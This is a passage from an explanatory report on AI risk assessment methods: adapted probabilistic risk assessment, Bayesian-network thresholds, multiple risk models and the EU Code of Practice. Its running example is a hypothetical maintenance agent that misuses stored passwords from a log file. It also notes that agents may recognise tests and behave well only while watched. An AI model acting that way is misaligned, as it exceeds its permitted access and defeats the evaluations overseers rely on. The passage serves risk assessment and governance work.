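Wisakanto and colleagues try to make such discoveries more likely by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, the method used in the reactor study, to AI. Assessors work through a list of the system's aspects in four categories: capabilities, specialised knowledge, affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act) and the areas of life where it could do harm. They imagine one aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, keep the others fixed and ask what harm becomes possible.

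For the maintenance agent, an assessor who reaches "access to stored passwords" would ask what could happen if the agent used every password it could find. That question leads the assessor to the log file even if nobody has thought of that attack before.

Assessors also look for harm from both competence and incompetence. The agent is good at finding passwords, which its developer doesn't want it to do, and bad at keeping customers' records safe. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that other methods often miss such combinations. A deeper assessment also covers interactions between pairs of aspects. With 20 aspects there are 190 pairs, which is a lot of work but possible. For the 1,140 groups of three, the assessors rely on known cases and their own ideas.

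Assessors trace each danger forwards from the AI system to the harm and backwards from the harm to its causes. They then choose one of six levels of severity and one of nine bands of likelihood, the lowest being less than one in a trillion. Broad bands make sense when there is no record to support an exact figure, but assessors still have to judge which band is right.

The headline result is the highest risk level found in any scenario, so it can understate the total risk, as the highest-rating rule in *MATRA* does. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, and readers should look at both.

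Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made categories may keep assessors from thinking of unusual dangers, and that no method can fully address dangers nobody has thought of. The framework doesn't need a parts list because it describes what the AI system can do, but a capability has no known failure rate either. A thorough assessment takes many experts and may require access that the developer won't grant. Experts who reviewed the framework liked its structure, but their approval doesn't show that it helps assessors find more dangers.

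### Thresholds and sets of models

Developers state many of their limits for AI risk in words rather than numbers, such as "meaningful uplift" for someone who wants to make a biological weapon, so two people can easily disagree about whether a system has crossed one. California's law SB 53 is more exact about severity. In Jackson and colleagues' summary, it concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but "plausibly" doesn't specify a probability.

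In an earlier paper, several of the same researchers proposed using Bayesian networks to express limits for AI-enabled cyberattacks as probabilities. Crossing a limit would lead to an audit or a pause in deployment. The networks include both defences and the AI system's capabilities, and analysts can update the probabilities after each test or incident, which helps them keep up with rapid change.

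How much a test should change the estimate may itself be uncertain. Suppose the developer of the maintenance agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will misuse passwords, and won't release it unless that chance is below 5 per cent. A test catches 60 per cent of agents with this problem and never accuses a sound one. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to:

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) = 0.043

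The developer can therefore release the agent. But if agents with the problem often recognise that they are being tested and behave well, the test might catch only 10 per cent of them. The chance then falls only to 0.091, and the developer has to hold the agent back. The same test result can lead to either decision, depending on a detection rate that the developer may have no way to measure. The network makes the assumed rate explicit, so an auditor can challenge it, but the network can't account for causes that nobody included.

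Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk models instead of looking for a single best one, partly because different decisions need different models. A regulator checking whether a system is over a limit needs precision near that limit, while a developer choosing safeguards needs a detailed account of how each one works.

Comparing several models of the same risk is also useful. For example, three models might estimate the yearly damage from the maintenance agent at $2 million, $5 million and $20 million, but all predict that removing stored passwords would prevent more damage than longer testing. The developer can act on that ranking without knowing which total is right. If the rankings differ, analysts can look for the assumption that causes the difference.

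Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share data or experts. Three models that all omit the log file may agree and still be wrong. Weather forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well in the past, a technique called Bayesian model averaging. For AI catastrophes there are no past predictions to score, so analysts would have to set the weights by judgement too. Each extra model also adds work for teams that already struggle to keep one up to date.

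### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice asks developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to estimate and model that risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) quotes the Code's definition of risk modelling as a structured process of "specifying pathways" by which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. According to Chin, the Code lists four systemic risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

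The Code avoids the term "threat modelling" because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin considers the distinction important, since a threat model implies that somebody intends harm, and some AI risks arise without anyone intending it. An attack tree therefore suits cyber offence but is probably too narrow by itself for loss of control. For risks involving feedback or cascading effects, Chin recommends methods such as STPA.

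The Code doesn't prescribe a method, which is reasonable for now because a rule that required one type of diagram could soon be out of date. Most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems, and the technology is changing too fast for a stable scientific consensus, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains.

However, regulators may receive results they can't compare. One developer might submit an STPA with no probabilities, while another submits a Bayesian network with a risk estimate of 3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues want developers to have incentives to disclose their assumptions and evidence. A regulator could then at least check whether both developers had considered the same routes to harm.
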